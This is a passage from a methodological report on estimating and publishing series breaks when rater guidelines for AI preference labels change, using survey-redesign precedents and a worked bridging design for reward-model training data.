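The linking factor is an estimate, so its error enters every backcast. In the time-series example, the cautious shares from 2022 to 2025 were 38, 42, 46 and 50 percent, and adding the linking factor of 6 points gives 44, 48, 52 and 56 percent. Each round has a sampling standard error of about 1.6 points, and the factor has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the standard error of each backcast is √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2.0 points.

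The four errors are not independent. If the true break was 5 points, all four backcasts are 1 point too high. The consequences depend on the comparison:

| Quantity | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Change between two backcast years | 2.2 |
| Change from a backcast year to 2027 | 2.6 |
| Average of the four backcasts | 1.4 |

In the first row the shared error cancels, so the old changes are as precise as before. In the second row it remains in full. In the third row, averaging reduces the sampling error but not the factor's error. An analyst who treated the backcasts as independent would get 1.0 instead of 1.4, and averaging more earlier rounds could not bring the correct figure below 1.2. The developer doesn't need the factor for 2025 and 2026, because both years have results under the old guideline (50 and 54).

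With a multiplicative factor, the shared error grows with the level of the series. The factor of 1.69 for older men's unemployment has a standard error of 0.25, which is 0.8 percentage points in a year when the old rate was 3.2 percent and 1.6 points when it was 6.4 percent.

The factor can be treated as exact or as an estimate with its own variance. *Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities* discusses fixing the break in the Dutch labor survey at the average gap in the parallel run. This can smooth the transition, but it ignores the uncertainty in the estimate. The paper considers it more natural to include the estimate's variance, as in the Dutch consumer confidence survey. In the Dutch unemployment series, the standard errors rose sharply during the redesigns of 2010 and 2012 and fell again as results accumulated.

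None of these standard errors includes uncertainty from the choice of scale. For the cooking category, the gap between 5.6 and 11 percent is much larger than the factor's standard error.

### Converting records instead of totals

A linking factor converts a published figure, but making new tables, such as the cautious share for short medical prompts, requires converting each old record. The best-known attempt to do this concerns occupations in the US census. The Census Bureau revised its occupation codes so much between 1970 and 1980 that researchers could hardly compare the two years, and recoding millions of old records by hand would have cost too much.

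Weidman (1989), in *Industry and Occupation Imputation*, describes the alternative, a joint project with the Social Science Research Council. Coders gave 1980 codes to 127,125 records from the 1970 census, which already had 1970 codes. The team then used these doubly coded records to convert about 1.7 million others:

1. For each old code, list the new codes that it turned into. Of 202 records with the 1970 industry code for libraries, 189 received one 1980 code and the other 13 were spread over three more.
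2. Model the new code with a chain of logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The first model for libraries separates the most common new code from the other three, the next separates the second most common from the remaining two, and so on. The predictors include sex, race, age, education and hours worked, plus earnings for occupations.
3. Draw five plausible sets of coefficients for each model, because the doubly coded sample is too small to determine them exactly.
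4. For each old record, use each set in turn to calculate the probabilities, then draw a new code at random.

This method, known as multiple imputation, produced five versions of the old data. If the team had always assigned the most likely code in the last step instead of drawing one at random, all the library records would probably have ended up in one category.

Clogg, Rubin and colleagues (1991), in *Multiple Imputation of Industry and Occupation Codes in Census Public-Use Samples*, report that imputing the codes took hundreds of regressions, many with too little data for the usual method. The industry predictors alone allowed 2,304 combinations of traits, but some models had as few as four records. Because a regression with so few records may have no finite solution, the team added a small amount of made-up data, spread evenly over the combinations. This pulls the predictors' effects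 toward zero, so the predictions of a model with little data stay close to the overall share.

To use the five versions, an analyst calculates the desired figure in each one and takes the average. With m versions, the variance is:

**total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/m) × variance between versions**

Suppose the developer converts the 2025 labels in this way, and the cautious share in the five versions is 54.2, 55.2, 55.6, 57.1 and 57.9 percent, for an average of 56.0. The sampling variance is about 2.5 and the variance between versions is 2.2, so the total variance is 2.5 + 1.2 × 2.2 = 5.1, and the standard error is 2.3 points. An analyst with only one version would report a standard error of 1.6 points, as though raters had used the new guideline in 2025.

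The accuracy of the conversion depends on which facts the model includes. In the double-labeled bank, 93 percent of the labels that were cautious under the old guideline stayed cautious under the new one, and 22 percent of the others became cautious. A model that used only the old label would apply these rates to every category. It would convert the 5 percent in the cooking category to 25 percent, far more than any linking factor would give. Most of the less cautious labels on cooking questions are probably clear-cut and would not have changed, but this model applies the same rate to them as to borderline medical ones. It also puts the 2025 total at 57.2 instead of 56, which reduces the remaining rise from 4 points to 2.8. Ordinary inconsistency in labeling adds to the error, because the model counts random reversals as part of the conversion.

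To choose predictors, the census team asked social scientists which variables they used most. The team left out most combinations of codes that occurred only once in the sample, so some rare conversions are missing from the data.

*Analyses of Public Use Decennial Census Data* (Schenker, Treiman and Weidman 1993) compares a large file with imputed codes to a small one with true codes. The census file has about 13 times as many records as the doubly coded sample, which helps greatly in studying small groups. However, all its imputed codes depend on the same 127,125 doubly coded records, so the uncertainty in the models doesn't average out as the file grows. Meyer (2009) later took the same approach, using doubly coded data to match occupations from other censuses to a common set of categories.

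### Race categories after 1997 and 2024

Race statistics need a bridge because the federal government has changed both the categories and the question. The 1977 standard put a person of mixed race in a single category, the one that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community" (Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026). The 1997 standard let people choose more than one race and separated Pacific Islanders from Asians.

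This complicated the calculation of death rates by race, because many states still recorded a single race on death certificates, while the 2000 census counted people who had chosen several. To bridge the two, the National Center for Health Statistics used its National Health Interview Survey, which asked people who chose more than one race which one best described them. The center modeled their answers and used the results to divide the census's multiple-race population among the single categories. This was effectively record-level conversion, with people who had answered both ways serving as the doubly coded sample.

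The latest revision by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2024) merges the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin into one and adds a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, whom the old standard counted as White. *Census Bureau Updates on Race/Ethnicity* (Jones, Marks and colleagues, 2024) presents a first set of bridging tools. Someone who chooses only "Hispanic or Latino" on the new form has no race under the 1997 standard, so the tools divide such people among the old race categories according to answers in the 2020 census. They assign 76.7 percent to White, 9.3 percent to American Indian or Alaska Native, 6.1 percent to Black and the rest to other categories.

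These proportions are national, so like any single factor they may not fit every place. Hispanic residents of Florida may describe their race quite differently from those of New Mexico. The Census Bureau was therefore working on separate factors for states and counties. It also planned to find people who had answered a combined question in a 2015 test and compare those answers with their 2020 answers. That is close to double labeling, although some people may have changed how they see themselves in those five years.

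Data that use the new Middle Eastern or North African category are easy to convert to the old series, since everyone in the category goes back to White, but converting old data to the new category is much harder. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) gives estimates for 2024 from 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on how one counts ancestry, race and language. Nobody can tell from the old data which of these estimates the new checkbox will match.

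Agencies have until March 2027 to submit their plans and until March 2029 to comply. In 2024 the Census Bureau expected to provide population estimates in both sets of categories for at least the rest of the decade. But in September 2026 the bureau proposed a rule that would end the census question on race (Wang 2026, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*). If the rule takes effect, the 2030 census would not provide answers for updating the 2020 proportions, and agencies would have to rely on surveys.

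### What to publish

Once a break has an estimate, someone has to decide what goes in the official record. For the running example, the options look like this:

| Choice | 2025 | 2026 | Printed with the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise history | 56 | 60 | A note that 2025 is a backcast |
| Leave history and publish the factor | 50 | 60 | Break of +6 points, standard error 1.2 |
| Print a warning | 50 | 60 | Part of the change may come from the guideline |
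| Start a new series | – | 60 | The old series ends at 50 |

Revising the earlier figures is the most convenient option for readers, who get one continuous series they can use at once. Van den Brakel and colleagues add that the office that collected the data is usually best placed to adjust it. If it doesn't, users have to make their own adjustments, which may all differ. But a revised series can look as reliable as a measured one, even where it rests on an adjustment factor from many years later, so the original figures should stay available.

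Polivka and Miller stated that the Bureau of Labor Statistics would not revise its official estimates to account for the 1994 redesign, and they offered their factors only as an aid to researchers. In 1996, however, the bureau reissued the figures for 1990 to 1993 with population weights from the 1990 census. These decisions are consistent because the bureau could recalculate the old figures with new weights from the records it had, but could only estimate how the new questions would have changed the old answers.

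The bureau was right not to revise its history after the first trial. It would have added half a point to decades of unemployment rates, then had to take most of it back. A developer with one earlier round and one estimated break also has good reason to leave its earlier results unrevised. If it publishes the 50, the 60 and the factor, readers can see all three, and a better estimate of the break would not require changing any published result.

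The General Social Survey had no single factor for joining its old and new series, because the effect of web collection varies among its nearly one thousand variables. NORC's *What's New in 2022* asks users to state that changes in 2021 and 2022 may reflect real change, new methods or both. NORC put off releasing harmonized trends until more researchers had commented on how to make them. A warning is the honest choice when nobody has a credible estimate, and it is easy to add. But the same warning covers questions with large and small breaks, so readers can't tell from it how large the break in any one question may be.

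Starting a new series makes sense when the old and new instruments measure different things, as NAEP decided about its science test in 2009. No conversion factor can turn scores on one subject into scores on another. The drawback is that a new series shows no trend until its second round. An overlap is still worth collecting. The Minnesota State Demographic Center's *New Federal Standards for Race Data Collection* lists the principle that any revision of categories should come with a crosswalk, or conversion table, at the time of adoption. The overlap can't be collected later, but an organization that has kept such a table can still link the new series to the old one if it regrets the break.

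## When the guideline changes because values changed

A developer who has estimated a series break will usually want to subtract it. The argument for doing so has two premises:

1. A trend in preference labels should report changes in people's judgments.
2. The effect of a revised guideline is not a change in people's judgments.

The developer should therefore remove the new guideline's effect from the trend. In the running example, that means reporting 4 points of the 10-point rise and leaving out the other 6.

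Whether the first premise holds depends on what the trend is used for. Anyone predicting how a model trained on the 2026 labels will behave needs the full 60 percent, because the reward model learns from the labels as raters gave them. Subtraction helps only in finding out whether people now want more caution.

The second premise has some experimental support. In the delivery game, changing only the question could change people's stated preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take this as a reason to treat such labels as survey measurements, which depend partly on the interface used to collect them.

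The argument also assumes that the remaining 4 points measure a change in judgments. That would be true if raters had understood the old guideline, which was kept word for word, the same way in both years.

### The same words, a different measure

The word "layoff" in the US Current Population Survey shows how that assumption can fail. The survey defines people on layoff as those waiting for an employer to call them back, and it counts them as unemployed even if they are not looking for work. But the old questionnaire had no question about being called back. *Layoffs and permanent job losses* (Bednarzik, 1983) reports that interviewers asked people who had not worked that week whether they had a job from which they were "temporarily absent or on layoff", and then asked the reason. The question worked only if respondents understood "layoff" as temporary.

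Most people once used "layoff" to mean a temporary separation from a job. Polivka and Miller report that by the late 1980s and early 1990s, the majority used it to mean a permanent dismissal. Bednarzik had already suspected in 1983 that some respondents understood it that way.

The agencies measured the problem in a telephone test from July 1990 to January 1991. In *Development of the Proposed Revised Current Population Survey*, Rothgeb, Polivka and colleagues describe how interviewers asked people reported as on layoff whether their employer had given them a date to return and, if not, whether they had any indication of being recalled within six months. Only 47.5 percent of 316 people in one version of the test, and 48.5 percent of 402 in another, expected to go back. If the official survey had the same problem, about half of the people it recorded as on layoff did not fit its definition.

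The miscounting had little effect on the unemployment rate. More than three-quarters of those who did not expect a recall had looked for work in the past four weeks, so they counted as unemployed anyway. In 1982, a recession year, people on layoff made up 22 percent of the unemployed. At that share, the people wrongly counted would have made up less than 3 percent of all the unemployed.

The larger error was in the data on reasons for unemployment. Bednarzik found that permanent job losses accounted for 53 percent of the rise in unemployment in the 1981–82 recession, compared with about 37 percent in each of the previous three. If some permanently dismissed workers were already describing themselves as laid off, the real shift toward permanent losses was larger than the published one. Keeping the old wording would have hidden more of any such shift as the meaning of "laid off" continued to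 change.

The 1994 questionnaire added the recall questions. Polivka and Miller estimate that the redesign significantly reduced the share of unemployed men classified as laid off but had no significant effect on men's overall unemployment rate. A researcher who subtracted this break to extend the old series would reintroduce the misclassification. Applying the 1994 factor to the 1960s would also be a mistake, because most people then still understood "layoff" in the survey's sense.

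A guideline that tells raters to avoid "harmful" responses could drift in the same way. Health researchers, who ask patients to rate their own quality of life over time, call this response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* lists three forms, each of which has a counterpart in labeling:

- **Recalibration:** a rater now expects a more serious risk before calling a response harmful.
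- **Reprioritization:** a rater gives privacy more weight than before, relative to physical danger.
- **Reconceptualization:** a rater starts to count emotional dependence on a chatbot as a kind of harm.

Reprioritization is a change in values by almost any definition. The other two may be changes in values or only in how people use a word. Patients' answers can also change because their health has changed. The response pairs in a fixed bank stay the same, so a steady shift under one guideline has to come from the raters. But the bank cannot show whether they have changed what they care about or what they call "harmful".

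In one method from education research, people rate their earlier selves again. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a program meant to reduce dogmatism, after which participants rated themselves as more dogmatic. The researchers suspected that the participants' standards had changed, so they proposed asking people after a program to rate both their present and their earlier selves, so that both ratings would use the same standard. The method relies on memory, and few raters will remember how they judged a response pair a year ago.

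Vignettes, or short descriptions of borderline cases, seem more practical for labeling. Martin and Polivka used them in *Diagnostics for Redesigning Survey Questionnaires* to study what people counted as "work". A developer could ask raters every year whether, for example, a chatbot harms a lonely user by encouraging daily conversations. If their answers change, the guideline's meaning has probably changed, even though its text has not.

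### Whose view the labels record

The second objection is that developers sometimes revise a guideline because public opinion has changed. Suppose news reports about bad medical advice make people warier of chatbots, and the developer responds with a stricter rule for medical questions. Subtracting the effect of that rule seems to remove part of the change the developer wanted to measure.

Whether the guideline changes when values change depends on how much the old guideline left to the rater. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, which ask for the rater's own view, from prescriptive ones, which tell raters to apply a standard someone else has chosen. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive guidelines, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive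 ones.

To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9 | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7 | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5 | 0.15 |

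Annotators given detailed rules came close to applying a single standard. Those given the short definition did not, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the group asked for personal feelings. They were apparently still using their own views, although the question asked about criteria. A developer therefore can't tell from the question's wording alone which kind of labels it is collecting. The experiment used one set of posts and measured agreement rather than change over time, but it implies that if raters follow a detailed rule closely, their labels will stay the same for as long as the rule does, even if their values change.

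Most guidelines settle some cases and leave others open. Suppose the old guideline in the running example settled 60 percent of the pairs and left the other 40 percent to the raters. If the raters' own preference for caution rose by 10 points on every kind of pair, the cautious share would rise by only 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. So the 4 points left after subtracting the break could reflect a 10-point change in values under this guideline, or a 4-point change under one that left every pair to the raters.

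This answers part of the objection. Under a descriptive guideline, warier raters will choose more cautious responses even with the old text, so the 4 points already include their change of mind. Under a prescriptive guideline, that change may not show in the labels until the rule changes. Keeping the break in the trend would not measure it, because the size of the jump depends on how the developer wrote the new rule. A strict sentence about medicine could move the labels by 20 points after public opinion had moved by 3.

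Even a purely descriptive guideline has limits. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's beliefs about a single item takes dozens or hundreds of annotators recruited from it. One study they cite had 641 annotators but only 15 examples. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators overrode their own judgments because they believed their answers would train an AI system. Their labels may then show what they think a model should learn, which can differ from what they like.

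### Three reasons for a revision

Some revisions only clear up an ambiguity. Suppose the old guideline was to prefer the "safer" response, raters disagreed about whether refusing a harmless request was safer than answering it, and the new guideline specifies that it is not. Nobody's values have changed, so there is a strong case for subtracting the revision's effect. It is harder to decide how much to correct earlier years. If raters had always been divided, the same correction may suit every round, but if the meaning of "safer" had gradually changed, as the meaning of "layoff" did, the correction should be smaller for earlier rounds.

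In other cases, the developer decides what counts as harm, as Google did in 2017 with its "offensive-upsetting" category for search raters. Fortune reports that the category covered the promotion of hatred or violence against groups defined by traits such as race or nationality, along with racial slurs, animal cruelty, child abuse and instructions for human trafficking or violent assault. A rise in flagged pages the following month would not have shown that raters had become less tolerant. Google was responding to public criticism, so its decision was related to public values, but the boundaries it set for the category determined how many pages raters flagged. Analysts should record the effect as a result of Google's policy and exclude it from any trend in raters' judgments.

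The hardest case is a revision that follows public consultation. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Liao, Durmus and colleagues developed a way to turn public input into principles for training a model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation about the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

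OpenAI sorted the resulting proposals into clarifications, where participants wanted what the existing principles already implied, and changes of principle, where they wanted something else. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also considered matters the participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. It did not check the final proposals with participants.

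If a new rater guideline followed from such a process, its effect would partly reflect public values. But a single consultation shows where the public disagrees with a rule, not whether that disagreement is new. Measuring a change requires asking comparable people the same questions again. Suppose two such surveys found that the public preferred the cautious response in 50 percent of the pairs in 2025 and 57 percent in 2026. The change in public values would then be 7 points, rather than the 10 points measured before subtracting the break or the 4 points left after subtracting it. The developer should still subtract the guideline's effect and report the two surveys separately.

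### When there is no settled preference

A third objection is that some labels do not express a settled preference, so a developer may have no judgment whose trend it could report. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) supports this with decades of survey research into non-attitudes, beginning with a 1964 study by Converse. He found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related.

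They looked for similar instability in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In each, they compared ratings by the same person of identical or similar material and called a gap of at least 15 points inconsistent:

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Chatbot responses | Harmfulness of prompts |
| Pairs of ratings compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 19.9% | 35.7% |

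In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

The PluriHarms percentage probably overstates the problem, because four of its seven pairs of prompts differed in how harmful they really were. Among the 281 comparisons of equivalent prompts, 29 percent differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. The 44 cases in PRISM were selected because they were inconsistent, so they don't show that most preference labels are non-attitudes. The paper accepts that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

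*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports similar evidence about moral judgments. People's views of which treatment was more ethical could reverse depending on how the researchers asked. The study concludes that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot.

Despite this objection, a developer can still estimate the break in the labels themselves. The 54 and 60 percent are shares of recorded choices, and the difference between them doesn't depend on what raters felt. If a fifth of the labels were coin flips under both guidelines, a revision that moved the other labels by 7.5 points would move the total by 6. If the raters without settled views followed whatever the guideline mentioned, most of the 6 points might come from them. In both cases, 6 points is the correct estimate, and the reward model would learn from those labels.

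Even given the reply, the other 4 points could still come from a change in the mix of annotators rather than a change in values. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half did. If the proportion of consistent annotators rose by 30 percentage points from one year to the next, the average rating would rise by about 4 points (0.3 × 13) without anyone changing their mind.

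Removing inconsistent raters is not a simple solution either. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed them, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer who introduced such a filter in 2026 without also applying it to the 2025 labels would therefore create another series break. The paper does not settle whether filtering produces better reward models.

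### Two records

No single series can show both what raters think and what the developer has told them to do, so it is better to keep two records. The first contains judgments of the same items under a fixed guideline (50 percent in 2025 and 54 percent in 2026), with a note on how much that guideline leaves to the rater. The second is a dated history of guideline revisions. Its 2026 entry would contain the old and new text, the reason for the change, and the estimated effect of +6 points (standard error 1.2).

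The reason for a guideline change affects how later readers should use the estimate. For a clarification, the entry should record how raters had understood the old wording. For a policy decision, it should record who made the decision and why. If the developer believes that public values have changed, the entry should cite the evidence so that readers can compare it with the trend under the fixed guideline.

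OpenAI already publishes something close to the second record for its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the changes made on August 18, 2026, including clearer guidance on handling false premises and the removal of advice written for older models. The entry gives little explanation for most of them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the usual reasons for changes in general terms, such as public feedback, ambiguities found in testing, new safety policies and new products.

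Dated versions also help evaluators judge the models themselves. When OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models followed the Model Spec better than its May 2024 models had, it acknowledged that policy updates might explain some of the improvement. In 2026 OpenAI again noted a small effect from measuring older models against newer policies. If the earlier versions are kept, evaluators can test each model against both the rules in force at its release and the current ones.

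## A bridging plan for preference data

Developers have revised their rater guidelines since before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank responses for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain that the team revised the contractors' instructions as it clarified confusing passages and worked out what it wanted to measure. Labelers first marked whether a response was "potentially harmful". The team dropped that field because it required too much guesswork about how someone would use the text, and relied on narrower fields, such as whether a response contained violent content.

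Labelers' priorities also changed between stages of the project, from helpfulness in the training data to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The evaluation instructions still favored a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical advice. The training and evaluation labels therefore came from different instruments, so a rise in caution between them would not show that the labelers' views had changed.

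Two years later, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), another OpenAI team, wrote in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that safety data "can become outdated as safety guidelines evolve" and that fixing it often means paying for new labels. In one of their experiments, some annotators preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. Their method replaces most human safety labels with yes-or-no questions that a language model answers about each response, such as whether it contains an apology. This makes a policy easier to update, but it doesn't measure how an update changes human labels.

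More recent revisions have mostly become public through the press. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* describes two versions of the guidelines for people who rate Apple's models. The March 2025 version added vaccines and elections to a list of sensitive topics and removed sections on intolerance and systemic racism. Apple denied that its policy had changed. The head of its contractor, Transperfect, said the company had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. Even if he was right, the labels could still have changed, since a new screen layout in the experiment with tweets moved label rates by up to 7 points under identical definitions.

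OpenAI faces a similar problem when it tests how well its models follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o and 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking on 596 prompts. OpenAI attributes a small part of the increase to changes in the Model Spec but does not estimate how much. It could do so fairly easily by regrading the same stored responses against an older version, because the AI grader receives the text of the Model Spec along with each response. It would also need to check the short grading notes for each prompt, which describe compliance with the current version.

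No developer appears to have published a bridging study for human preference labels, in which comparable raters judge the same response pairs under an old and a new guideline. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) comes closest. Its researchers had an AI system relabel human-labeled response pairs under a set of safety rules, then trained separate reward models on the old and new labels. The models trained on the new labels usually did better on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. But the rater and the rules both changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules.

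Developers may well run such studies internally, but outsiders would have little chance of knowing. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Google says it trains on human preference data, but Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* lists the company's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed".

### How a guideline enters a pairwise label

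Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

**probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

The difference between two responses' scores is the log odds that a rater chooses A over B, as Ouyang and colleagues note, so equal scores give A a 50 percent chance. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to every score would leave the choice probabilities the same. A guideline that made raters more generous to all responses could therefore raise ratings on a seven-point scale without changing any pairwise labels. A revision affects pairwise labels only if it changes how much weight raters give some trait.

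One way to express this is to write the score as a weighted sum:

**score = caution weight × caution + length weight × length + …**

Mu and colleagues build part of their reward this way, with 18 to 23 features for each type of request. When the raters are human, the weights describe how they settle trade-offs. OpenAI gave caution versus helpfulness as an example when it introduced CoVal, a dataset of the standards people apply to AI responses.

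Suppose that in every pair in the bank of 1,000, the more cautious response has one extra unit of caution and the two responses are otherwise equal. The log odds of a cautious choice then equal the caution weight:

| Round | Cautious share (%) | Caution weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, old guideline | 50 | 0 |
| 2026, old guideline | 54 | 0.16 |
| 2026, new guideline | 60 | 0.405 |

0.16 is the natural logarithm of 1.17, the odds at 54 percent. The revision raised the weight by 0.245, the logarithm of the linking factor of 1.28.

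Real pairs are less evenly matched. Suppose the cautious response is better in other respects by 2 points of score in half of the pairs, and worse by 2 points in the other half. Most raters would then make the same choice whatever the guideline advised about caution. For the overall share to rise from 54 to 60 percent, the caution weight would have to rise from about 0.38 to 0.91, more than twice the increase in the first example. A 6-percentage-point break can therefore come from a mild or a strong change in priorities, depending on how closely matched the pairs are.

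Traits that occur together cause another problem. Cautious responses are often longer because they add a warning, so a revision that tells raters not to penalize length can raise the cautious share even if raters give caution the same weight as before. The table compares these explanations, with length measured in units of 100 words:

| Caution weight, length weight | Cautious share when the cautious response is 100 words longer (%) | Cautious share when it is 100 words shorter (%) |
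|---|---|---|
| Old guideline: 0.56, −0.40 | 54 | 72 |
| New guideline, caution counts more: 0.805, −0.40 | 60 | 77 |
| New guideline, length counts less: 0.56, −0.155 | 60 | 67 |

If every cautious response in the bank is 100 words longer, the two explanations give the same result. They differ only on pairs where the cautious response is shorter, such as a brief refusal next to a long answer. A developer who wants to know why the labels changed should include many of these pairs, then estimate the weights with a logistic regression of the choices on the differences in traits.

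### The 10 points, divided

With the double-labeled round, the running example has three of its four cells:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old guideline | 50 | 54 |
| New guideline | ? | 60 |

At a fixed guideline, the cautious share rose by 4 points. The revision added the other 6.

If the developer kept only the two percentages, the 4-point rise could be due to chance, because the standard error of the change is about 2.2 points and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 8.4. If it kept the label for each pair, it can get a more precise estimate without collecting new labels by comparing the years pair by pair. For example, if the labels of 160 pairs changed, 100 toward caution and 60 away from it, the standard error is 1.3 points and the interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5.

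Some of the 4 points may also come from a change of raters. Suppose half of the labels in each year came from people who worked in both years. Under the old guideline, these people chose the cautious response 51 percent of the time in 2025 and 53 percent in 2026. The raters who left chose it 49 percent of the time in 2025, and their replacements chose it 55 percent of the time in 2026. If the raters who left would also have moved by 2 points, then 2 of the 4 points come from changed judgments and 2 from turnover. Checking that assumption requires new labels from the people who left, which is a reason to invite some of them back for the bridge.

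The remaining cell, 2025 under the new guideline, can only be modeled, as in the log-odds backcast of 56.1 percent, because raters in 2026 can apply either guideline but can't return to the views they held in 2025.

### The full design

A developer planning its next revision could proceed as follows:

1. Archive the old guideline, interface and rater training, with a version number, before anyone edits them.
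2. Draw two sets of response pairs: the fixed bank and a random sample of current items.
3. Change only the guideline, or cross it with any other change.
4. Randomly assign production raters to the old or the new guideline.
5. Swap the two groups halfway through.
6. Stop at a size set in advance.
7. Publish the results under both guidelines.

Along with the guideline, the archive should include screenshots, practice items, answers to raters' questions and any rule for excluding inconsistent raters. Ouyang and colleagues trained their labelers in an onboarding process and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so some of the working rules may have existed only in those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed, using a delivery game, that training and question wording also matter.

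Frequent edits are hard to bridge one at a time. Bridging 70 updates a year with 2,000 labels each would take 140,000 labels, while grouping them into four releases would take 8,000. If an edit can't wait for the next release, such as a correction to dangerous medical instructions, the developer can make it at once and still use the version archived at the last release as the old arm of the next bridge. That bridge estimates the combined effect of all edits since the last release, which is enough to adjust a trend from one release to the next.

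The bank keeps the trend comparable, but its responses come from models that people may no longer use. The sample of current pairs shows how the revision changes the labels that now go into training. If the revision adds 6 points on the bank and 9 on current pairs, the developer should adjust the trend by 6 points, and the training team should expect a 9-point shift in its new labels. A larger effect on current pairs would make sense if the new rules concern something recent, such as agents that spend a user's money.

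The developer will also need to replace some of the bank's pairs eventually. If it replaces 200 of the 1,000, it should calculate the change from the previous year on the 800 that remain. Otherwise, if the new pairs are less evenly matched, the difference could look like a change in preferences. Raters can keep labeling the 200 retired pairs for one more round, in case the new ones produce different results.

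Changing two things at once is risky because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the old guideline gives 54 percent on the old screen and 57 on a new one, while the new guideline gives 60 on the old screen and 66 on the new one. The new guideline alone adds 6 points and the new screen alone adds 3, but together they add 12 instead of 9. Perhaps the new screen displays the guideline beside the responses, so raters follow it more closely. Only a crossed design, with all four combinations, would reveal the extra 3 points. When there are too few raters for four groups, it is better to launch the guideline and the screen a few months apart and bridge each separately.

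Random assignment and a swap, which guard against a trial effect like the one in the 1994 labor survey, can fit into the six-week contract that Lambert describes as typical:

| Weeks | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Calibration on the draft guideline with a separate team; no bridge labels | Same |
| 3–4 | New guideline | Old guideline |
| 5–6 | Old guideline | New guideline |

The final text has to be ready by the end of week 2. If the developer finds another ambiguity in week 3, it can note it for the next release or restart the bridge, but it should not edit the text partway through. Carry-over is most likely in weeks 5 and 6, when group A goes back to the old rules. The analysis plan should therefore specify whether the main estimate uses all four weeks or only weeks 3 and 4. Choosing after seeing the results would let an analyst pick the more convenient number.

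A stopping rule prevents a similar mistake. Suppose a revision has no effect, and an analyst tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first result significant at the 5 percent level. The chance of reporting a false break is about 14 percent instead of 5. When a break is real, stopping early also tends to overstate it, because the analyst is more likely to stop after a batch with a large gap.

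Showing that a revision did not matter takes more labels than many developers would expect. If a developer is willing to ignore a break smaller than 2 points, the whole confidence interval should lie between −2 and 2 before they treat the break as negligible. With 1,000 double-labeled pairs, of which 14 percent change labels, the interval extends 2.3 points to each side, so it can't fit within that range even if the estimate is zero. The developer needs about 3,700 pairs for an 80 percent chance that it fits. Finding "no significant difference" in a small bridging study is therefore not a good reason to join two series without a note.

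A team with little money should at least archive the old instrument and have its current raters label the bank under both guidelines. The extra cost is modest next to the cost of an ordinary training set. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields up to 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, and Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled them all into one dataset. A bridge that uses rankings should therefore count prompts, not comparisons, when it calculates precision.

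Finally, the developer should publish the old-guideline and new-guideline results as separate series that overlap in 2026, rather than only a single corrected number. It should also report the number of pairs and raters and, where privacy allows, the individual labels. A second overlap in 2027 would show whether the difference between the two series has stayed the same.

### Separate reward models

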